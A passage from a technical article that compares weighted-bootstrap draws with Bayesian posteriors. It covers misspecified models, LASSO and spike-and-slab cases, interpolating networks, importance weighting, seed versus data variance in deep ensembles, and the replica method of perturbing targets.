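at the true parameters. With $\alpha=1$ the draws then have covariance $H^{-1}/(n+1)$, which equals $H^{-1}/n$ to first order. The argument that Newton and colleagues give for the WBB is the same expansion around the penalised optimum, again for a correct model. An analyst who tunes $\alpha$ on validation data is no longer aiming at this posterior.

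### When the model is wrong

If the model is wrong, $G$ and $H$ generally differ. The posterior still has covariance $H^{-1}/n$, but the draws have covariance $H^{-1}GH^{-1}/n$, known as the sandwich covariance. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2017) proves this limit for a broad class of smooth losses, including ones that are not likelihoods. Both distributions centre on the same fit, which approaches the parameters with the lowest expected loss on new data.

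Suppose a hospital models its daily admissions as Poisson, which assumes the variance equals the mean. Over 100 independent days, the admissions have a mean of 4 but a variance of 12. The Poisson loss for a mean $m$ is $m-x\log m$, which gives $H=0.25$ and $G=0.75$. The standard deviation is 0.20 for the posterior of the mean and 0.34 for the draws. The average of 100 such days has a true standard deviation of 0.35, so the posterior's 95% interval contains the true mean only about 74% of the time, while the interval from the draws comes close to 95%. If admissions varied less than a Poisson model assumes, the posterior would be too wide. Pompe's *Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification* states the general result that when the model is wrong, intervals from the draws keep their coverage in large samples, but intervals from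 the posterior may not.

The sandwich covariance does not correct for dependence between examples. If the hospital's file lists every day twice, $H$ and $G$ stay the same while $n$ doubles, so both variances halve even though the duplicates add no information. A training set with ten scans of each patient has a milder form of the same problem, which the analyst can address by drawing one weight per patient.

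The gain in prediction is smaller. Pompe collects results showing that when $G$ and $H$ differ, the weighted draws give a better predictive distribution than the posterior in large samples, measured by expected negative log-likelihood. In the hospital example, the same kind of expansion gives an advantage of about $2/n$, or 0.02 per prediction. If the admissions really follow a negative binomial distribution, using a Poisson shape adds about 0.40 to the expected negative log-likelihood per prediction, so choosing a better model would help about twenty times as much.

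A power posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, can predict better still. Pompe proved that, for a model with one parameter, it predicts better than the weighted draws in large samples if $G/H$ is between 1 and $1/\eta$. The ratio is 3 in the hospital example, so $\eta=0.25$ meets this condition. That posterior has a standard deviation of 0.40, which is wider than correct coverage of the mean requires, but the extra width helps predictions by partly making up for a predictive distribution that is too narrow. The spread that gives the best predictions therefore doesn't always give the best intervals for a parameter.

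### The case for each target

The argument for the posterior is that it is a rule for updating beliefs. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) extends this rule to parameters defined by a loss. The updated belief is proportional to $p(\theta)\exp\{-s\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)\}$, where $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $s$ sets how fast the analyst learns from data. It reduces to the ordinary posterior when $s$ is 1 and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The prior is explicit, and processing the data in two batches gives the same answer as processing them together. Weighted runs have no such updating rule, so draws from earlier data cannot simply serve as the prior for new data.

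Lyddon and colleagues instead start from uncertainty about the distribution that produced the data. They define the parameter as whatever minimises the expected loss under that distribution, and give the distribution a Dirichlet process prior, which is a prior over whole distributions. As the strength of this prior goes to zero, the posterior puts random Dirichlet probabilities on the observed examples. Each set of observation weights is then one plausible version of the population, and the corresponding run finds the best parameters for it. They call this the loss-likelihood bootstrap. Under this interpretation, the draws are exact posterior draws at any sample size, provided that every run finds the true minimum. The interpretation relies on Rubin's assumption that the sample already contains every possible value, and it leaves no place for prior knowledge about the parameters.

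This reading suits neural networks better in principle, because few people believe that a network with a normal prior describes how their data arose. The parameters are a means of making predictions, and "the best parameters for this population" still has a meaning when no parameters are true. *Sampling from density power divergence-based generalized posterior distribution via stochastic optimization* (2025) also gives a practical reason, noting that posteriors built from general losses can have several peaks, so Markov chain methods need care.

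Lyddon and colleagues also use the bootstrap to set the learning rate of the loss-based posterior. They match a one-number summary of the information in the two distributions, which gives

$$s=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HG^{-1}H)}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}.$$

In the hospital example $s$ is 1/3, which triples the posterior variance so that it matches the variance of the draws. With several parameters, a single number cannot match every variance. For two independent means with variances 0.5 and 2 and the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, $s$ is 1.25 and the posterior variance is $0.8/n$ for both, while the draws have variances $0.5/n$ and $2/n$. The paper tests both methods on 1,000 German credit customers with a linear classifier, over 100 random splits, and finds error rates very similar to those of an ordinary support vector machine, though error rates do not measure calibration.

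Lyddon, Walker and Holmes (2018), in *Nonparametric learning from Bayesian models with randomized objective functions*, connect the two targets through a parameter $c$ that expresses trust in the model. Setting $c$ to zero gives the weighted bootstrap, and letting it grow without limit recovers the usual posterior. Before each run, they take a draw from the model's posterior, simulate extra observations from it, and add them to the data. With $n$ real examples, the simulated observations receive on average a share $c/(c+n)$ of the total weight, so $c=100$ gives them 10% when $n=900$. The user chooses $c$, and they suggest dropping the model once its share falls below a threshold. With $c=1$ and a threshold of 0.0001, that happens at about 10,000 examples. The scheme is difficult to use with a large network because it needs posterior draws before it can start, although approximate ones will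 do.

### The prior behind the draws

Newton and colleagues cannot use the first-order argument to show that their draws correspond to a particular prior, even the one that matches the penalty, because any smooth prior that is positive near the truth leads to the same limit.

The prior reappears in the next term of the expansion, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Pompe shows that, in this term, a penalty with a fixed weight of 1 has the same effect as the corresponding prior, but the draws also contain a shift that depends on the model. Leaving out the penalty is therefore not the same as using a flat prior. Lyddon and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, the closest match is the square of the Jeffreys prior, a standard default prior based on how informative an observation is. For a Poisson mean $m$, this square is proportional to $1/m$. If a ward's daily admissions follow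 a Poisson distribution and total 40 over ten days, a flat prior gives a posterior mean of 4.1, while the draws centre on 4.0. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.6.

When the data are weak, WBB draws can differ greatly from the posterior. Suppose there is one normal observation $y$ with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the prior on $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior has mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71, whatever $y$ is. A WBB run minimises $\tfrac12w_1(y-\theta)^2+\tfrac12w_0\theta^2$ and returns $y\,w_1/(w_1+w_0)$. With exponential weights, $w_1/(w_1+w_0)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the draws are uniform between 0 and $y$. They have the same mean as the posterior, but their standard deviation is $0.29|y|$, which is zero when $y=0$.

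This happens because random penalty weights change how strongly the penalty pulls each run towards zero, but the target is always zero. In a network with a squared penalty, every exactly minimised draw therefore has the same value in any direction that the training data leave undetermined, while the Bayesian posterior keeps the full width of the prior there. One remedy is to randomise the point towards which the penalty pulls.

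The LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of each coefficient, shows the mismatch even more sharply. Newton and colleagues work out the case of one observation with noise variance 1 and penalty $\lambda|\theta|$. The weighted solution is a soft threshold:

$$\theta_w=\mathrm{sign}(y)\,\max\Bigl(|y|-\lambda\frac{w_0}{w_1},\,0\Bigr).$$

The draw is exactly zero whenever $w_0/w_1$ is at least $|y|/\lambda$, which for exponential weights has probability $\lambda/(\lambda+|y|)$. The corresponding prior is a Laplace distribution, a smooth density apart from a corner at zero, so the Bayesian posterior gives the single value zero no probability at all. For $\lambda=1$ the two compare as follows:

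| Observation $y$ | Draws exactly zero | Mean of the draws | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.61 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 17% | 3.21 | 4.00 |

One draw in six is zero even though the observation is five standard deviations from zero, which is overwhelming evidence against a zero mean. That is too many, even for an analyst who wants some probability on zero because they have reason to think many coefficients are zero. Fixing the penalty weight at 1 doesn't help, since 18% of the draws are then zero.

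Marin, Loong and Westveld (2023), in *BOB*, point out that the existing guarantees all assume the sample size goes to infinity, and that there is no general method for choosing the weights at a given sample size. For mixtures of normal distributions, they search for the weight distribution whose draws lie closest to the Bayesian posterior. This recovers the posterior better than the competing methods they tried, but it is useful only to someone who wants that posterior.

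### Coverage in a regression simulation

Intervals can be good even when the draws match the posterior poorly. Newton and colleagues simulated linear regressions with 40 to 120 correlated predictors and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. In two sparse settings ten coefficients were non-zero, and in a dense setting every coefficient was 1. According to the tables, one series of runs had 50 observations (100 according to the text) and the other had half as many observations as predictors. For each setting they generated 500 datasets and took 200 draws with the WBB and 200 with a Markov chain for the Bayesian LASSO. The WBB draws used a separate random weight for each coefficient's penalty.

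| Setting | Coverage of 95% intervals, WBB | Bayesian LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, ten coefficients of 1 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Sparse, five of 1 and five of 10 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Dense, all coefficients 1 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 1.00 |

In the dense setting, the Bayesian intervals were far too wide, and the WBB's coverage was closer to the nominal level where it differed most from the posterior. The two methods chose the penalty strength differently and used slightly different priors, so they were not computing quite the same thing. With 40 predictors and 50 observations in the dense setting, the WBB's estimates had a mean squared error of 1.77, against 0.67 for the Bayesian estimates, but the WBB had the smaller error from 60 predictors upwards.

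The sparse results are weaker evidence than the reported coverage suggests, because that coverage is averaged over all coefficients. Of the 120 true coefficients, 110 are zero, and a method that often returns exactly zero will usually cover those. If it covered all 110, the average of 0.95 in the first setting would mean that it covered only 40% of the non-zero coefficients. The paper does not report coverage separately for the two groups. The dense setting has no zero coefficients to raise the average, so its coverage of 0.91 to 0.96 is more convincing, although it applies to a linear model that was correct by construction.

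### Guarantees when there are many parameters

The covariance formula assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow. *Bayesian Bootstrap Spike-and-Slab LASSO* (Nie and Ročková, 2020) studies a model with one parameter for every observation. Its prior mixes a narrow Laplace distribution, for negligible effects, with a wide one for real effects. For a clearly non-zero effect, the posterior standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt n$, but a WBB draw differs from the observation by only about $\lambda_1/(nw)$, where $\lambda_1$ is the penalty of the wide component and $w$ is the observation's weight. With $n=100$ and $\lambda_1=0.1$, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 and half the draws lie within 0.0014 of the observation. For effects that are truly zero, nearly all draws are exactly zero. Reweighting has little effect when each parameter is estimated from a single observation,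 because the weight only changes the balance between that observation and the penalty.

Nie and Ročková's own method also moves the centre of the prior at random in every run. They prove that its posterior contracts, meaning that nearly all the draws end up within a stated distance of the truth as the data grow. *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020) explains that the natural benchmark is the minimax rate, the best worst-case rate that any estimator can achieve, because no posterior can contract faster. If $q$ of $n$ means are non-zero, the method's draws reach this rate, with a total squared error of order $q\log(n/q)$. For 100 non-zero means among 10,000, this is 460 up to a constant, compared with 10,000 when each observation, with unit noise, is used directly as the estimate of its mean.

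The theorem requires the averages of $1/w$ and $1/w^2$ to be finite, but for the usual exponential weights both are infinite because some weights are very close to zero. Nie and Ročková show that with $\alpha$ below 2, the error on the non-zero means can become arbitrarily large. Their guarantee allows $\alpha$ to grow slowly with the size of the problem, but a larger $\alpha$ also narrows the spread from reweighting. The value of $\alpha$ that reproduces the posterior's width in small models is therefore unsuitable here.

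Nie and Ročková (2022), in *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference*, prove a more general theorem about the weighted optima themselves. It allows any fixed $\alpha$, including 1, and convergence rates slower than $1/\sqrt n$. But it requires a bounded loss, which rules out cross-entropy unless the predicted probabilities stay away from zero. The expected loss must also rise at least quadratically away from the target, and the model must have limited capacity to fit random signs. A network that can memorise random labels is unlikely to meet this last condition at a useful rate.

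For LASSO regression with a fixed number of predictors, Ng and Newton find that no single growth rate of the penalty lets the draws both select the right predictors and have the correct normal spread. A two-step version of the optimisation achieves both, even when the number of predictors grows.

Contraction describes how close the draws are to the truth, but calibration also depends on how widely they spread. If every run returned the same accurate estimate, the draws would contract as fast as that estimate converges, but the resulting intervals would have zero width and would almost never contain the truth.

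### What a deep network breaks

A deep network violates most of the assumptions behind the covariance formula:

| Assumption | Why the derivation needs it | In a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of parameters | $H$ and $G$ settle down as data accumulate | There are often more parameters than examples |
| Smooth loss | The Taylor expansion needs second derivatives | Common piecewise-linear units put kinks in the loss |
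| Invertible curvature | The formula contains $H^{-1}$ | Some changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged |
| A unique optimum, with the weighted optima close by | The expansion holds only near $\hat\theta$ | Runs from different seeds end far apart |
| Exact minimisation | The derivation sets the gradient to zero | Training usually stops before the gradient vanishes |

Some of these failures are harmless, such as when runs reach equivalent optima that differ only in the order of the hidden units. Others change what the spread measures. When runs end in optima that represent different functions, the draws include variation from the seed, which may be a useful part of the uncertainty but is not in the formula. When training stops before the gradient reaches zero, each draw misses its optimum by an amount that depends on the optimiser's settings.

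A more basic problem arises when a network has many more parameters than training examples. The digit-recognition network of Newton and colleagues had 109,386 parameters and apparently 500 training examples. $G$ is then an average of 500 outer products, so if the penalty has either no random weight or a single shared one, the draws around any one optimum can vary in at most 500 directions to first order. A posterior with a normal prior has some width in all 109,386 directions. Many of the remaining directions may not affect predictions, but moving along others can change predictions for unfamiliar inputs while leaving the training losses unchanged.

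*Ribbon* states that its theorems do not justify using the method in networks with more parameters than the data can determine, and presents its network experiments only as empirical evidence. Full retraining with random weights has the same limitation. Without the assumptions, the intervals are not guaranteed to have the right width, though they may still be well calibrated in a test. The formula also suggests a more specific failure when a network fits every training example almost exactly, because each $g_i$ is then close to zero, and so is $G$.

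## Why random weights can lose their effect in large networks

If a network fits every training example exactly, its loss on each one is zero. If losses cannot be negative, its parameters then minimise the weighted sum of the losses for any positive observation weights. Any other parameters that minimise this sum must also have zero loss on every example, so all sets of positive weights share the same minimisers. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, credit a version of this argument for convex losses to Wen, Yu and Greiner.

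Fitting the training data this closely is called interpolation. A large network usually has many interpolating solutions, and they can disagree about new inputs. Reweighted runs could therefore still differ if the random weights affected which solution training reaches, but in linear regression they don't affect it.

### A regression with more parameters than examples

A linear model with three parameters is trained without a penalty on two examples, with inputs $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ and targets 4 and 5. The parameters $(1+t,\,2+t,\,3-t)$ fit both targets exactly for any $t$. For the new input $(1,0,0)$ they predict $1+t$, so the data do not constrain this prediction at all.

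Gradient descent on half the weighted squared error changes the parameters at each step by a multiple of

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-x_i^{\top}\theta)\,x_i,$$

which is always a combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If training starts from zero, the parameters keep the form $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ throughout, and only $a_1=1$, $a_2=2$ fits both targets. Every run therefore ends at $(1,2,3)$. The weights alter the path and the speed, but they drop out of the end point. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the general result is

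$$\theta_\infty=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,$$

the interpolating solution with the smallest norm.

Every draw now predicts exactly 1 for the new input, so the spread is zero. But the prediction still depends on the targets, since it equals $(2y_1-y_2)/3$. If the targets carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.75 across newly collected sets of targets, and the reweighted runs capture none of this variation.

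Random starting parameters do make the prediction for the new input vary across runs. Both training predictions stay constant along the direction $(1,1,-1)$, so gradient descent never changes the part of the starting point that lies along it. With independent standard normal starting values, the prediction for the new input has a standard deviation of 0.58, all of it due to the seed.

### The effect fades before interpolation

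El Karoui and Purdom (2018), in *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-dimensions?*, studied least-squares linear regression when the number of parameters is a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the number of examples, with $\kappa$ below 1. They found that the usual bootstrap methods fail as $\kappa$ grows. Resampling the residuals gives intervals that are too narrow, and resampling whole examples gives intervals that are too wide.

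Their analysis of reweighted examples, for normally distributed inputs, leads to a formula for how far the variance of the refits is from the true sampling variance of a coefficient:

$$\frac{\text{variance of refits}}{\text{true variance}}\to\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\left[\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa-\mathbb E\,(1+cw)^{-2}}-\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\right],$$

where $c$ solves $\mathbb E\,(1+cw)^{-1}=1-\kappa$. Evaluating it for exponential weights and for Efron's bootstrap, and taking square roots, gives these ratios of standard deviations:

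| Parameters per example | Exponential weights | Efron's bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.71 |

Exponential weights give too little spread because the fit passes closer to each example as parameters are added, so reweighting the examples changes it less. Efron's bootstrap gives too much spread because it leaves examples out. At $\kappa=0.5$ a resample has only about 1.26 distinct examples per parameter, and the refits become erratic. The two schemes agree when there are few parameters, so a user who has only seen small models would have no warning of either problem.

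The formula covers only linear regression, up to one parameter per example, so it doesn't apply directly to deep networks. It still gives reason for caution with them, because random weights with the same variance can produce errors in opposite directions when a model has many parameters.

### Classification with cross-entropy

Classifiers need a separate argument because cross-entropy never reaches zero. For a yes-or-no label, the margin $m$ is the amount by which the network's score favours the right answer. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is positive for every finite $m$ and close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. If some parameters classify every training example correctly, enlarging them raises all the margins and lowers the loss, so training without a penalty keeps enlarging them.

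An observation weight then matters less and less, since

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 3 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 1.1. This is a large change when margins are around 2, but it becomes negligible as they grow to around 200. For a linear classifier on separable data, Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro showed that the parameters converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given norm. Wang and colleagues use whole-number weights to explain why reweighting does not change this solution. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as listing it three times, and duplicates do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

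As the parameters grow, each draw's predicted probability for any input off the decision boundary tends to 0 or 1. In the limit, all draws give the same prediction with full confidence, which is worse for uncertainty estimates than a loss of spread alone.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the limit is the same for any fixed positive weights and bounded how fast a linear classifier approaches it. After $t$ steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

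$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, the weights lie between $1/M$ and $M$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the normalised weights are from $p^*$, which describes how much each example contributes to fixing the boundary. Because of the logarithm, halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The smallest of 50,000 exponential weights averages 0.00002, so $M$ is around 50,000 and the bound is useless for any feasible training run. The theorem describes the limit that WBB runs approach, but training may stop far from that limit.

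For nonlinear networks, the result is weaker. Xu and colleagues show that as the regularisation penalty shrinks to zero, the smallest normalised margin approaches its maximum whatever the example weights, provided that the network separates the data and meets conditions such as having no bias terms. This doesn't prove that networks trained with different example weights compute the same function, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still disagree on new inputs.

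### Experiments on reweighted networks

The experiments came before this theory. Byrd and Lipton (2019, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They weighted one class more heavily than the other, by factors of up to 256, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, the effect had vanished for most weightings. It also vanished when they flipped 5% of the training labels at random, so the result did not depend on clean labels.

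On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of the runs that differed only in their seed. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes much of the seed's influence. Still, a 256-fold change in class weights did not alter the labels noticeably more than a change of seed did.

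Byrd and Lipton gave every example in a class the same weight, whereas the WBB draws a separate weight for each example. Random weights partly cancel out among similar images, so if anything they should move the decision boundary less than a class-wide weight does. However, their experiments tracked only predicted labels, and probabilities can vary between runs that agree on every label.

When Byrd and Lipton instead removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss did not undo the shift. A weight of zero also removes an example from training, so its loss need not be zero and the zero-loss argument does not cover it.

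Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replaced it with a loss that falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ for large margins. Weighting this loss by $w$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$ instead of subtracting $\log w$, so the weight's effect stays proportional to the margin as margins grow. They prove that a linear classifier then converges in direction to the minimiser of $\sum_i w_i/m_i^{\alpha}$, which depends on the weights.

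Suppose there are two training examples, both of the positive class, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that the margins are the two parameters. The ratio of the first parameter to the second tends to 1 under cross-entropy, whatever the weights, and to $(w_1/w_2)^{1/(\alpha+2)}$ under the new loss. If the first weight is eight times the second, the limit under the new loss is 2 for $\alpha=1$ and about 1.4 for $\alpha=4$.

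In network experiments, Wang and colleagues kept training after reaching 100% training accuracy on an imbalanced set of cat and dog photographs and on a set of celebrity faces. Weighted polynomial losses beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. They were correcting for a known difference between training and test data, and did not measure the spread of random draws. Using their loss in a WBB would restore some spread, but the amount would depend on $\alpha$, and the loss is not the negative log-likelihood that links WBB draws to a Bayesian posterior.

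### What early stopping and penalties restore

Early stopping and a squared penalty on the parameters (an L2 penalty) both keep the margins finite, so the weights keep some effect. In the simplest regression, there is one example with input 1, target 1 and weight $w$, and one parameter $\theta$ that starts at zero. The loss is half the squared error, multiplied by $w$. If training stops at time $t$ (the step size times the number of steps), the fitted value is close to $1-e^{-wt}$. Training to the end with a penalty $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ gives a fitted value of $w/(w+\lambda)$.

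| Training choice | Fit with weight 0.5 | Fit with weight 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $t=1$ | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Stop at $t=5$ | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Stop at $t=20$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty $\lambda=1$ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Penalty $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Penalty $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The data are identical in every row, yet the disagreement between the two draws ranges from almost nothing to nearly half the target. With many parameters, the penalised solution is

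$$\theta_w=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda W^{-1})^{-1}y,$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of observation weights. They enter only through $\lambda/w_i$, so for any fixed set of weights their effect shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is small.

A Bayesian can defend one value of $\lambda$ as expressing the prior, although the draws still do not vary in directions that the data leave undetermined. The number of training steps has no such interpretation. People usually choose it for accuracy or convenience, but it also affects the width of the intervals.

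Other routine choices also affect whether the weights keep their effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty of 0.001 preserved some of it, but dropout during training did not. In a residual network, the effect was still present after 1,000 passes over the data with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, but disappeared without batch normalisation. They could not identify the mechanism.

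Training length matters most for networks that start from a pretrained model. Practitioners typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the predictions of their most heavily weighted versions settled. Random weights may therefore still have plenty of influence after short fine-tuning.

### How much of the spread comes from the data

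Jain and Bates measured the two sources of variation in the same networks. They drew $B$ sets of Dirichlet weights and, for each set, trained $B$ networks with different seeds. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble of $B$ networks on the unweighted data. With $B=25$, this takes 650 networks in total.

For each test input, the mutual information between outcome and parameters is the sum of a data part and a seed part. The seed part is the disagreement among networks trained with the same data weights but different seeds, averaged over the sets of weights. The data part is the disagreement that remains after averaging each set's predictions over its seeds. Suppose there are two sets of weights with two seeds each. Networks trained with the first set give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and those trained with the second give 0.7 and 0.3. The seed part is 0.092 nats. The averages for the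 two sets are 0.7 and 0.5, so the data part is 0.021 nats, or 23% of the seed part.

Jain and Bates summarised a whole test set by fitting a line through the origin that predicts the data part from the seed part. A slope of 1 would mean that the two parts contribute about equally.

| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Slope | Slope minus $1/B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
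| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 900 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The last column corrects for a bias in the method. Averaging over $B$ seeds leaves $1/B$ of the seed variance, which the method treats as data variation. When disagreements are small, this adds about $1/B$ to the slope, or 0.04 for 25 seeds and 0.10 for the 10 used on ImageNet, so slopes of that size would appear even if the weights had no effect. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the seed matters more than the reweighted data on all four tasks.

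Interpolation is one possible reason for the small slopes, but Jain and Bates did not test it, and the tasks differ in other ways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained whole networks from random starting values. For AG News, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model, and for the skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one. With pretraining, less of the result depends on the random seed, which alone would raise the slope.

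The observation weights had not lost all their effect either, since reweighting made single networks less accurate. Their average accuracy fell from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 51% on ImageNet.

A slope of 0.11 could mean that a new training set would hardly change the network's predictions, or that positive weights do not show how much it would change them. Switching to multinomial weights roughly doubled the CIFAR-10 slope, which at least partly supports the second explanation. Training on less data did not show which explanation was right. The slope was 0.21 with 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) and 0.22 with 25%, so the seed affected predictions more than the weights did even with the smaller set.

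The slopes do not justify Jain and Bates's suggestion that practitioners who want less uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. A bigger ensemble makes the average prediction steadier but does not change the expected disagreement between members, apart from a small-sample bias. More data may reduce the seed part as well as the data part. If the data part falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as large-sample theory predicts, it drops about twentyfold between 2,500 and 50,000 images. Since the slope only halved, the seed part would have fallen about tenfold.

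### Should variation between seeds count as epistemic uncertainty?

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, treat variation from the data and variation from the seed as separate parts of epistemic uncertainty. Seed variation can persist even with unlimited data, so it doesn't fit well if epistemic uncertainty is defined as what more data could reduce. Their definition avoids this problem by also including uncertainty that a better model or a different learning algorithm would reduce.

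There is a good case for counting disagreement between networks trained with different seeds as uncertainty. If two networks fit the data equally well but disagree about a patient, the data do not determine the patient's risk, and a doctor who sees only one network's prediction should know that. The objection is that a seed contains no information about patients, so the amount of disagreement reflects the training procedure.

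The three-parameter regression supports both views. With standard normal starting values, the spread across seeds is exactly the Bayesian posterior for noise-free targets under a standard normal prior. Doubling the scale of the starting values doubles the spread, and starting every run from zero removes it. The starting distribution therefore acts as a prior in this model, and the spread is as trustworthy as that prior. In deep networks, the starting distribution corresponds less closely to a prior.

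Jiménez and colleagues used synthetic data with a known function to test how much variance the common methods capture. They trained networks on 20 independent datasets with 10 seeds each to measure the total variance from data and seeds, then compared it with the estimate from a deep ensemble of 10 networks. The deep ensemble underestimated this variance because all its members were trained on the same data. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated it.

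Neither source includes an error that every network makes. Where the synthetic function oscillated quickly, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so they disagreed little, and the noise variance they learned was too large because it absorbed the error. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This is a sensible default, but a spread inflated by failed runs or a wide starting distribution may not be a lower bound.

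### Why deep ensembles use the full data

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, considered bagging, which trains each ensemble member on its own bootstrap resample of the data. Bagging made performance worse in their experiments, so they trained every member on all the data. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, also found that bagging reduced predictive performance. An ensemble gains most when its members are individually accurate and make different errors. Bagging creates these differences when a model would otherwise fit the same data the same way every time, as many simple models do. Networks trained with different random seeds already differ, and a member that misses part of the data is usually less accurate.

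These are good reasons for someone who wants the best predictions, but an interval for the underlying function also has to allow for the data having come out differently. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the variance of an average over $M$ members as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{M}.$$

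Adding members reduces only the second term, because all members share the same training set. If both variances are 1, using five members reduces the total from 2 to 1.2, and adding more cannot reduce it below 1.

They measured the two variances by simulation, using random forests fitted to real datasets as the known truth. On protein data, they trained 50 networks on the same targets and another 50 on freshly simulated ones. The data accounted for most of the variance with fewer than 5,000 training examples and still contributed to it with many more. In four smaller simulations, the data variance was about 0.6 to 1.0 times the seed variance.

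These ratios are mostly higher than those of Jain and Bates. The tasks differ, since these were small regression networks with an L2 penalty, but the perturbation differs too. New targets change even a network that fits every example exactly, as they did in the three-parameter regression, whereas new positive weights may leave such a network unchanged.

Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, the method that Sluijterman and colleagues propose, put the data variance back without changing the ensemble's predictions:

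1. Train each member on the full data, saving its state after 70% of the training passes.
2. Simulate a new target for every training input from the member's own predicted mean and noise variance.
3. Return to the saved state and repeat the last 30% of training with the simulated targets.
4. Estimate the data variance from the squared differences between each member and its retrained copy, and the seed variance from the differences between members.

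Starting from the saved state is meant to return the copy to the same local minimum, so that the difference reflects the new targets rather than a new seed. The interval is the ensemble average plus or minus a multiple of the square root of the variance above, where the multiplier comes from a $t$ distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. The method requires 30% more training, and its coverage was closer to the nominal level than an ordinary deep ensemble's in seven of eight simulations.

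The method separates the two variances only approximately. In three of the four smaller simulations, the sum of the estimates was within 5% of the true total, but in the fourth, based on robot-arm data, it was 22% too high. The method also relies on each member's estimates of the mean and the noise. A network that fits its training targets exactly tends to estimate almost no noise, so the simulated targets barely differ from its predictions.

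## Perturbing the training targets or the prior instead of the weights

If a network fits every training example exactly, new positive weights may leave it unchanged, but new targets force it to change. The replica method therefore adds noise to the targets. It needs to know how large the noise in the data is, which suits physics, where experiments publish error bars with their measurements. It has three steps:

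1. Add a fresh random error to every training target, drawn from the known noise distribution.
2. Train the model on the altered targets and store the result as one replica.
3. Repeat with new errors.

The replica method adds noise to targets that already contain experimental error. Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles are similar, but they simulate targets around the network's own predictions.

The spread of the replicas depends on the noise the analyst assumes. In the hospital admissions example, the Poisson model understates the variance, so the spread of replicas with Poisson-sized noise would be too narrow by the same amount as the posterior, while observation weights give nearly the right width. Replicas lack that protection against a wrong noise model, but unlike observation weights, they still have an effect when the network fits the training data exactly.

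### Why replicas are exact in linear regression

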